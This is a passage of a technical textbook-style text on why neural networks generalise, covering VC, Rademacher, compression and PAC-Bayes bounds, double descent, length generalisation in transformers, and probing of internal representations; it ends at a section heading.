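The guess-and-check bound in the last section works because a network that often errs is unlikely to get every training example right by luck. Generalisation theory extends this reasoning to networks that make some training mistakes, and to weights that gradient descent finds. Almost all of it assumes that the training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the aim is to bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error rate on the training examples and its error rate on new ones, called its true error.

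### The simplest bound

If a single classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its error on n random examples is likely to be from its true error. The probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), which is about 0.07% for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02.

Training chooses the classifier after seeing the data, so it may pick one that was merely lucky. With N candidates, the probability that any of them is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. If we set this probability equal to δ and solve for ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

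|true error − training error| ≤ √((ln N + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one candidate and only 3.0 for a million, because it depends on the logarithm of N, the number of candidates. A network with W weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16W) possible settings, so ln N is about 11W. The margin is below 100 percentage points only when there are more than about 5.5 examples per weight.

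A guarantee that holds for all candidates at once is called uniform convergence.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

If the weights are real numbers, there are infinitely many candidate networks, but they can label a finite set of examples in only finitely many ways. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. It is 3 for a single threshold unit with two inputs. A straight line can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points allow all sixteen labellings. For example, no line can separate the corners of a square the way XOR labels them.

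For a class of VC dimension V, the margin is at most a constant times √((V + ln(1/δ))/n), whatever the distribution. A guarantee of this kind that holds for every distribution exists if and only if V is finite, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They also point out that V need not match the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

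*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives the VC bound on how far a ReLU network's true error can exceed its training error. For d layers of width h and n training examples, the bound is on the order of dh/√n. A network with ten layers of width 10,000 has about a billion weights. With a million training examples and a hidden constant of 1, its bound is 100,000/1,000 = 100, or 10,000 percentage points. This is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 100%, and it would remain so until there were more than 10 billion examples.

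Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Give each of n random inputs a label of +1 or −1 by coin flip, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the products of label and output. The complexity R is the expected value of that average. It is 0 for a single function and 1 for a class that can fit every labelling. For the pair "always yes" and "always no" with 100 inputs, it is about 0.08. With probability at least 1 − δ,

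true error ≤ training error + R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If R is 1, the bound is vacuous however many examples there are.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks can fit noise. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, and trained standard networks on it twice: once with the true labels and once with random ones. They did not adjust the training settings for the second run. Without data augmentation or weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the accuracies were:

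| Network | Weights | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

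Both runs used the same architecture, training method and number of examples. A bound that depends only on these must also hold for the random labels, where the gap is about 90 points, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels. Capacity alone therefore cannot explain why the networks did well on real photographs. Arguing that gradient descent reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express does not save the explanation, because gradient descent found the weights that fit the random labels.

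Explicit measures against overfitting do not explain the success either. Random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's accuracy on new images only modestly, from 85.75% to 89.05%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The network maps each input to a different point on a line, then connects the required values with straight segments. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, such a network has 103,072 weights.

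### When uniform convergence fails altogether

One possible fix is to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that training produces on the data of interest. Many later bounds do this by measuring the size of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated such bounds for a five-layer network on images of handwritten digits. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, but the bounds became nearly five times as large. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

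They then constructed a linear classifier for which no version of the repair can work. Each input has a signal part, which determines its label y (+1 or −1), and a noise part of D random numbers with a total squared length of about 32. One pass of gradient descent over m examples produces a weight vector that combines the signal with the sum of all the noise parts, each multiplied by its label. Suppose m = 1,000 and D = 10 million. The classifier is right when y times its output is positive, and that product is:

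- about 4 on a new example, because the signal contributes 4 and the unfamiliar noise only about ±0.3
- about 4 + 32 = 36 on a training example, whose own noise is part of the weights
- about 4 − 32 = −28 on a training example with the sign of its noise reversed

The classifier is almost always right on new examples, but it is wrong on every example in the mirror image of its training set. This mirror image is as probable a dataset as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share δ of all datasets. If δ is at most a quarter, the bound must still hold for some training set and its mirror image. The classifier learned from that set has a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on the mirror image, so the margin must be nearly 100 points, even though every classifier under consideration generalises almost perfectly.

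The theorem requires D to be somewhat larger than m and concerns gradient descent without explicit regularisation. It applies to two-sided bounds on the gap, which are the kind existing techniques provide. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, explained below, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network did well on random test points but misclassified every training point after they moved it to the other sphere and changed its label to match.

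This is consistent with the theorem that learning requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learnability in general, while the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution. Another answer is to simplify the classifier before bounding its error. Removing the noise weights from the linear classifier leaves few weights and gives a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this but object that the bound then applies to a different classifier, and that in their example nothing can extend it to the original one.

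### Fitting noise without harm

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data perfectly and still predicting well on new examples. A linear model with five weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is always 10, but the labels of the four training examples are noisy: 9, 11, 12 and 8. Every example has a shared feature equal to 1. Each training example also has a private feature, which equals 0.5 for that example and 0 for all others.

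Infinitely many settings of the weights fit these labels. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Its shared weight is 40/(4 + 0.5²) = 9.41, and the private weights make up the difference between 9.41 and each label. For the label 12, the private weight is 5.18, since 9.41 + 0.5 × 5.18 = 12. A new example has a private feature that training never used, so that feature's weight is still 0 and the model predicts 9.41. The private weights that memorised the noise in the training labels don't affect this prediction.

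If the private features equal 10 instead of 0.5, the shared weight is only 40/104 = 0.38. The model still fits the training data perfectly, but its predictions are useless. Whether overfitting is benign depends on the relative sizes of the features.

Noisy labels also show why a small gap between training error and error on new examples is the wrong goal for a network that fits its training labels perfectly. If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, even the best classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. The network has no training error, so its gap is at least 10 points, and as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, more data cannot bring it below that.

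### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls and then rises. In double descent, the error falls again once the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces this effect with a linear model in which every feature is the correct answer plus independent noise.

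Let the answers and the noise both have variance 1, and let there be 20 training examples. With d features, where d is at most 18, the average squared error of the least-squares fit on new examples is

(1/(d + 1)) × (19/(19 − d)).

The left factor is the error of the best possible weights, which falls as more features help to average out the noise. The right factor is the price of estimating d weights from 20 examples. Beyond 20 features, many settings fit perfectly and gradient descent from zero picks the smallest one, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the examples and y lists their answers. The errors for 30 or more features are approximate:

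| Features | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 1.00 |
| 19 to 21 | infinite |
| 30 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

With 20 features, only one set of weights fits the training examples perfectly, and it often includes huge weights that cancel on those examples but not on new ones. With 1,000 features, the perfect fit with the smallest weights spreads them over all the features and comes close to a plain average, which removes most of the noise. This works because every added feature carries some information. If the added features are useless, the error can still fall after its peak, but it may never return to its earlier minimum.

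Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous in 2019, although Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989. Alicia Curth and colleagues have objected that for several methods the second descent disappears when parameters are counted by their effective number, but their analysis does not cover deep networks.

### Bounds based on compression

The simplest bound treats all N candidates alike. Suppose we instead give each candidate h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow its guarantee to fail with probability P(h) × δ. The total probability of failure is still at most δ. Solving for the margin as before, but only in the direction that matters, gives

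true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound now depends on the weight that P, called the prior, assigned to the network that training found, rather than on the number of candidates, so the class may even be infinite. The prior does not have to be true, because a poor choice only loosens the bound.

The prior can be based on file size. If a compression scheme, fixed in advance, stores a network in C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) can be as small as about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. In the procedure Wilson describes, one trains a network by any method, measures its training error, compresses it, and puts the file size into the formula. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the small Inception network at 16 bits per weight would have a margin of about 1,350 points. If it could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the margin would be 26 points. Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees an error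 of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, so a network that fits a typical random labelling needs a file of about 166,000 bits. The margin is then at least 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", replace the single network with a distribution Q over networks. A common form is

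average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL(Q‖P) is the average, over networks drawn from Q, of ln(Q/P). This helps if the weights need not be exact. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and works equally well with each of them anywhere in a quarter of its allowed range. With a uniform prior, the KL term is 1,000 × ln 4, or about 1,390. Specifying the same weights exactly at 16 bits each would cost about 11,090.

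### Guarantees for language models

A language model's loss is usually measured in bits per token, the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous. The formulas above require a loss with an upper limit, which this one lacks, so theorists mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over all tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits.

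*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first bounds for language models that beat guessing. The researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained GPT-2 models by adjusting only a small set of numbers, so that the models would compress well. The upper bound on the smallest model's loss was 12.12 bits. The same architecture trained normally had a bound of 70.76 bits, which is worse than guessing, but its measured loss on held-out text was 4.35, far better than the compressed model's 10.53. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

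A training set has far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proves a bound that counts every token as a data point, even though each token depends on those before it. Computed on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound gives useful guarantees for Meta's Llama 2 models after ordinary compression to two bits per weight. However, it bounds only the average loss if the next token after each context in that dataset were drawn again, not the loss on new contexts.

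| Source | Model | Guaranteed bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small, compressed | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small, uncompressed | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 13B | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 70B | 6.39 | 14.97 |

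The guarantee for the 7-billion-weight model also limits its error in predicting the next token to 47.50%. The limit for the 70-billion-weight model is higher, at 58.26%, even though that model fits the text better, because ten times as many weights make the margin about three times as large.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound by using how much the loss varies from token to token. In its typical case, with 20 training tokens and three bits per weight, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). With a training loss of about 2 nats, this guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. If the ratio of tokens to weights stays fixed, the bound improves as models grow, because the loss varies less and the weights can be rounded more coarsely.

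*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active internal features, which are fewer than the weights. It reports bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97 bits. These bounds are only modestly better than guessing, and the one for GPT-2 is vacuous with 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000.

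Useful guarantees are easier to obtain for fine-tuning, because the bound has to account only for the change to an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied models trained by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a second model to reproduce its skills through an update with very few adjustable numbers. This update was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84–97% of the first model's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracies exceed those of the base models by 9–51% and come within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' actual accuracies. The guarantee holds only if the base model was not already trained on the fine-tuning examples, because the prior must not depend on them.

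If someone uses 100 examples to choose a 20-token prompt from GPT-2's vocabulary, a prior that treats all prompts alike gives a margin of about 105 percentage points between performance on those examples and performance on new ones. A margin above 100 points guarantees nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this with priors that favour some prompts over others.

### Is generalisation still a mystery?

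Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Polynomials and other simple models can also fit noise and still generalise, provided that they are biased towards simple fits where the data allow them. The bound with a prior is decades old and accounts for this behaviour, while VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a flexible class even if training picks a simple member of it. He adds that larger networks often compress better after training. He does not think gradient descent is essential, since experimenters have used guess and check to find small networks that generalise about as well. He considers it an open question why larger networks tend towards compressible solutions and how networks learn useful internal representations.

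Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves a gap in the explanation. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to a small generalisation gap, without assuming anything about which functions are true. The newer accounts rely instead on a preference for simple individual functions, and how simple a function is depends on how it is described. The same function can have a short file under one scheme and a long one under another. A compression bound is tight only if a network with a short file under the chosen scheme fits the data. Expecting such a network to fit is a substantive assumption about photographs or text, and calling it Occam's razor does not justify it. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several justifications, including that the world is simple or that people collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns available, but endorse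 none.

The two sides agree on the theorems but disagree about what would count as an explanation. Wilson is right that benign overfitting contradicts no mathematics and is not unique to neural networks. But a compression bound gives a guarantee for a network only after training has found it, and does not predict that training on a given kind of data will find a compressible one. The guarantee is also often for a much worse network, as the GPT-2 figures show. So it is still a real question why training on natural data leads to compressible functions, though a narrower one than why networks generalise at all.

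### Weak guarantees and no-free-lunch theorems

All the bounds in this section are upper limits on error, so a weak one is no evidence that a network fails. The uncompressed GPT-2 model, for example, had a vacuous guarantee but predicted held-out text well. The VC bound must hold for every distribution, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a class too complex for such a guarantee may still work well on the distributions that matter. Proving that a network will fail requires a lower bound for a particular task and training method, such as those for parity in the last section. In practice, the error on a few thousand examples kept out of training is a far better guide to performance on new examples than any of these bounds, because the network is a single candidate chosen before it is tested on them.

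The no-free-lunch theorems, associated with David Wolpert, state in their simplest form that all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible target. For example, suppose each of the eight three-bit strings is labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the correct labels of six. The other two have four possible labellings. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one labelling, one right in two, and neither right in the fourth, so its average accuracy on them is 50%. People sometimes cite the theorems as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist.

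Nearly all the targets in this average have no pattern. There are 2^1,024 ways to label the strings of ten bits, and fewer than one in 2^511 has a description at most half as long as the full table of answers. A learner can therefore do well on targets with short descriptions and slightly worse than chance on the rest without contradicting the theorem. Wilson argues that one architecture succeeds on images, text and tables because real data tend to have short descriptions and neural networks are biased towards them.

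A textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, says that for every learner that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a target and a distribution for which it errs on at least an eighth of inputs, with probability at least one in seven. This version gives a bound for a specific target rather than an average over targets, but that target may not be one that anybody wants to learn. The theorem also applies to every learning method, so it doesn't show a limit specific to neural networks.

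## Inputs longer than or different from the training data

The guarantees in the last section assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A guaranteed error of 1% still allows a network to fail on every member of a group that makes up 1% of that distribution. If that group makes up half of the inputs in use, the error can reach 50%. If the group never occurs in training, the guarantee places no limit on the error for that group. This happens when a network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols receives longer ones.

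### Do networks only interpolate?

Critics often say that neural networks "only interpolate", that is, they work between their training examples but not beyond them. "Between" usually means inside the convex hull of the examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The hull of two points is the segment joining them, and the hull of three is a triangle. Predicting for an input inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for one outside it is extrapolation.

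By this definition, networks that classify images extrapolate almost all the time. Suppose the examples are random points in a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. About 99% of new points lie more than 0.954 from the centre, because nearly all the volume of such a ball is close to its surface. A flat cut through one of these points, perpendicular to the line from the centre to that point, removes a cap with less than 10⁻⁵² of the ball's volume. The new point is outside the hull unless a training example falls in that cap, and even among a billion examples, there is practically no chance that one does.

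Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found the same pattern in real images. They took 512 features per image from a network trained on ImageNet and kept a few at random. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet's test images were inside the hull of the training images, compared with 26% for 20 features and 1% for 30. They also cite a theorem as showing that new points in a ball are almost surely inside the hull once there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples, or about 10¹³ for d = 100. The cap argument shows that this figure is far too low, which strengthens their conclusion.

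Balestriero and colleagues show that even data along a single winding curve needs exponentially many examples, because the number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Having only a few ways to vary therefore doesn't help with images if those variations trace out a curved shape.

Under other definitions the claim can be true, but it means something different. Many researchers call a network "interpolating" if it fits its training data perfectly. Many networks do, but this definition covers only their behavior on the training examples, not on new ones. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts an input as extrapolation only if the training distribution could never produce it. A new photograph of the usual kind is then interpolation, whether or not it lies inside the hull. Under this definition, the claim is that networks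 fail on kinds of input absent from training, which is true for some tasks and architectures and false for others.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A trained ReLU network's output must eventually follow a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. For a network with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, Xu and colleagues proved that the difference between the output's slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions just outside the training range.

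Suppose a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. The slope of x² at 1 is 2, and a line that continues with that slope reaches 19 at x = 10, where the correct answer is 100. A steeper line could pass through 100 by luck, but a straight line matches x² at no more than two points, so more examples between −1 and 1 would not help.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the target is itself linear, the network learns it everywhere, even outside the training range, given enough examples and training data that extend in every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when some input features were always positive in training or never varied. Xu and colleagues compare such data to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

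A designer can therefore help a network extrapolate by building the nonlinear part of a task into the architecture or the inputs, so that the network has to learn only the linear part. For example, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes in a road network repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest sum. A message-passing network that takes the minimum over neighbours has to learn only the addition, and in the experiments it extrapolated well to graphs with unfamiliar sizes and road lengths. The more common version, which adds up the messages from neighbours, did not extrapolate well.

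Changing the inputs helped a network predict how bodies move under gravity. Xu and colleagues gave it each body's mass times its displacement, divided by the cube of its distance. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it reduced the error on masses and distances outside the training data. However, someone has to know the right formula or search for it.

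### The RASP-L conjecture

For transformers, the most studied kind of extrapolation is length generalisation, success on inputs longer than any seen in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes a conjecture about when it occurs. The conjecture uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line translates into at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program has no loops and can do little with positions except compare them and move to the next or previous one. According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

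| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 50 | Nearly perfect at 100 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | Median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying distinct symbols | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Copying a string of two repeating symbols | None known | Various | Fails |
| Addition and parity | None known | Various | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

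The results differ between the two copying tasks because only one requires the model to use exact positions. When all symbols are distinct, the model can find in the input the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows. When symbols repeat, that symbol can match several places in the input.

Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to modify tasks that models had failed. For addition, they marked each digit with a letter, writing 54 + 37 as a5 b4 + a3 b7, and had the model write the last digit of the answer first. Most models trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the answer in normal order, models failed on such carries until the training data included long carries more often. Writing out intermediate steps with similar markers also let models solve parity at length 50. But when no short program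 could produce the steps, writing them out made it harder for models to find the most frequent symbol.

### A theorem for an idealised learner

Nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that no RASP-L program could solve a given task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, extended to let programs also refer to nearby positions and to regular patterns such as every second position.

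The theorem concerns an idealised learner that, for each n, is given the correct outputs for all inputs of length up to n/2. Among the transformers that match these outputs exactly, it picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, where simplicity includes few layers, low precision, small weights and little attention based purely on distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then from some n onwards the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of length up to n. In the proof, the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all those mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

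C-RASP programs can compute majority and recognize correctly nested brackets of one type. They provably cannot compute parity, add numbers, copy arbitrary strings, or solve a simple memory task in which most symbols are blanks and the model must report the last non-blank symbol.

The experiments used ordinary gradient descent, with training inputs of length up to 50 and test inputs of length 101 to 150. Transformers generalised on the 13 of 17 regular languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. It also compares two languages that look nearly the same. One contains all strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, the other all strings built from ab and aabb. When transformers were trained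 on strings of up to 50 symbols, their accuracy on longer strings differed sharply between the two languages.

To see why, suppose a program tracks the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In the first language, every time a b takes this difference from 0 to −1, another b must take it from −1 to −2 exactly once before it returns to 0. The program can check this by comparing the counts of these two steps. In the second language, the difference may rise to 1 or 2 and then fall straight back to 0. The forbidden string ab·aababb has the same number of each kind of step as the permitted string aabb·aabb, so the program cannot use these counts to tell them apart.

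The theory has exceptions. C-RASP predicts that one retrieval task is hard to extend to longer inputs, but Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could do it. Other architectures can also do better. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that repeating a block of layers more often on harder inputs improved results on copying, parity and addition.

### How long the training inputs must be

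The theorem guarantees success from some length onwards but does not specify that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can take a limit on the size of a C-RASP program and compute a training length that is always sufficient, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is impossible. Transformers with fixed precision do have a bound, but it is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

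If a string may contain at most k ones, a C-RASP program can decide parity by listing the allowed even counts, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise to longer strings for every k. But they fail at k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It points out that the program's size grows in proportion to k, and proves that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in that size. A program of size about log k can check whether a string has more than k ones, so a number of training strings polynomial in k is enough for that task, and transformers generalise well on it. These upper bounds are consistent with the failure at k = 50 but don't prove that it had to happen.

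Lengthening the training strings can help far more than adding more of them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives a bound for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, trained on random strings. The bound depends on a threshold C, roughly the number of symbols needed to expose every difference between the learned function and the correct one. With two symbols, the number of training strings required is inversely proportional to the chance that K coin flips give at least C heads, where K is the maximum training length. For C = 15, this chance is 1 in 32,768 at K = 15 and 57% at K = 30, so doubling the length reduces the required number of strings by a factor of about 19,000. Beyond that, extra length helps little, and adding strings is more useful.

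### Chains of thought on longer inputs

A transformer with suitable weights can carry out any algorithm by using a chain of thought. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that learns from short chains can continue correctly on longer ones. They proved that if a C-RASP program can produce the chain for a task using a fixed vocabulary, then the task is in TC0. So when a model must work at every length, chains of this kind do not take it beyond TC0, which is already the limit for a single pass.

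This is because, once the chain begins, a C-RASP program can use only a small summary of the input: a fixed number of counts, a few symbols near the input's end, and its place in any regular pattern. With three counts and 1,000 input tokens, there are at most 1,001³, or about a billion, combinations of counts, compared with 2^1,000 possible strings of bits. The summary determines the entire chain, however long it runs, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute the summary and look up the answer in a table of polynomial size.

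Tracking five shuffled cups is a task outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1. To do it, the chain of thought has to look up instruction k in the input at step k. A transformer with suitable weights can do this, but no C-RASP program can do it at every input length.

Under the theorem, the idealised learner must fail repeatedly on a task outside TC0 as the training length grows, but only when test inputs may be longer than training inputs by some factor that the theorem does not specify. The theorem therefore does not show that a model trained on 1,000 tokens fails at 2,000. It covers models with absolute position encodings or none, and Kraus and colleagues expect the same result for the encodings most current models use.

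The barrier disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the input. Kraus and colleagues place a unique "signpost" token next to each input symbol, so the model can find a place in the input by matching the signpost there instead of calculating the position. The proof relies on an extension of C-RASP from *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026). Programs in this extension can check whether two such tokens match even if the tokens did not appear in training.

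Besides signposts, the model needs a way to work out what a memory cell currently contains. If the chain records that the model wrote 1, 1 and then 0 to a cell, the counts are two 1s and one 0, and the model cannot tell from them which came last. Kraus and colleagues therefore record only changes. Changes to a cell that starts at 0 must alternate between 1 and 0, so the cell contains 1 exactly when there have been more changes to 1 than to 0. With signposts and this record of changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer inputs, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. The distance-based position encoding of Jiang and colleagues also overcomes the barrier.

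A real model cannot have infinitely many signposts, but it doesn't need them because its context window is limited. A window of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts, and training can cover them all by starting each example's signposts at a random point in the sequence.

Kraus and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. For the five cups, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. Parity, which is in TC0, needed a different chain but no signposts. The model writes "even", "odd", "even" and so on until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input, and the last word is the answer. For 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", so the answer is odd. This chain requires only a comparison of counts. It worked at twice the training length, while the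 usual chain, which goes through the input bit by bit, failed. These results come from the best three of seven training runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse.

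## What a network's internal representations show about its limits

Tests on longer inputs can show that a network's method doesn't work on them, but not what the method is. To find the method, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its units output for a given input. An input's representation at a layer is the vector (list) of that layer's activations.

### Present, readable and used

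Consider a layer with two activations that copy the input bits x₁ and x₂, in a network whose output is simply x₁.

- Information is present if some function of the activations recovers it. Here x₁, x₂ and their XOR are all present.
- It is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the activations and a threshold are enough. That holds for x₁ and x₂ but not for XOR, because no single threshold unit computes XOR.
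- It is used if the output depends on it. Only x₁ is used.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If a linear probe succeeds on new inputs, the property is linearly readable. A probe with a hidden layer can show that the information is present, but the probe may do much of the computation itself, as it would for XOR here. Neither kind of probe can show that the network uses the information. In this example, a probe predicts x₂ perfectly, although the network doesn't use it.

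To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers overwrite activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes as expected. In the example, changing the copy of x₁ flips the output and changing the copy of x₂ does nothing. Shi, Li and colleagues grade claims about representations on six levels in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A successful probe supports only claims at the lower levels. The highest level requires an explanation that predicts the results of interventions it was not designed to fit.

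### An algorithm for modular addition

Occasionally, researchers can work out nearly the whole algorithm. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 112. The network represents each number as an angle and adds angles with trigonometric identities such as

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb).

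It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Addition modulo 12 can be pictured this way on a clock face. Each hour is 30°, so 9 + 5 combines angles of 270° and 150°. The identity gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the matching identity gives a sine of 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, and the neighboring answers 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

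With 113 numbers on one clock face, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's score of 1. The network widens this gap by adding up scores for five values of ω. At one of them, 2π × 52/113, an answer that is off by one scores −0.97.

Interventions supported this account, since removing the five frequencies ruined the network's performance while removing everything else did no harm. The network had trained on only 30% of the possible pairs, so it was not looking up memorised sums. The result shows that, for this architecture and task, suitable weights exist and training can find them, but it does not show how other networks add. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in the same year that some networks learn a different algorithm for the same task, depending on their architecture and training settings.

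### How many directions fit in a space

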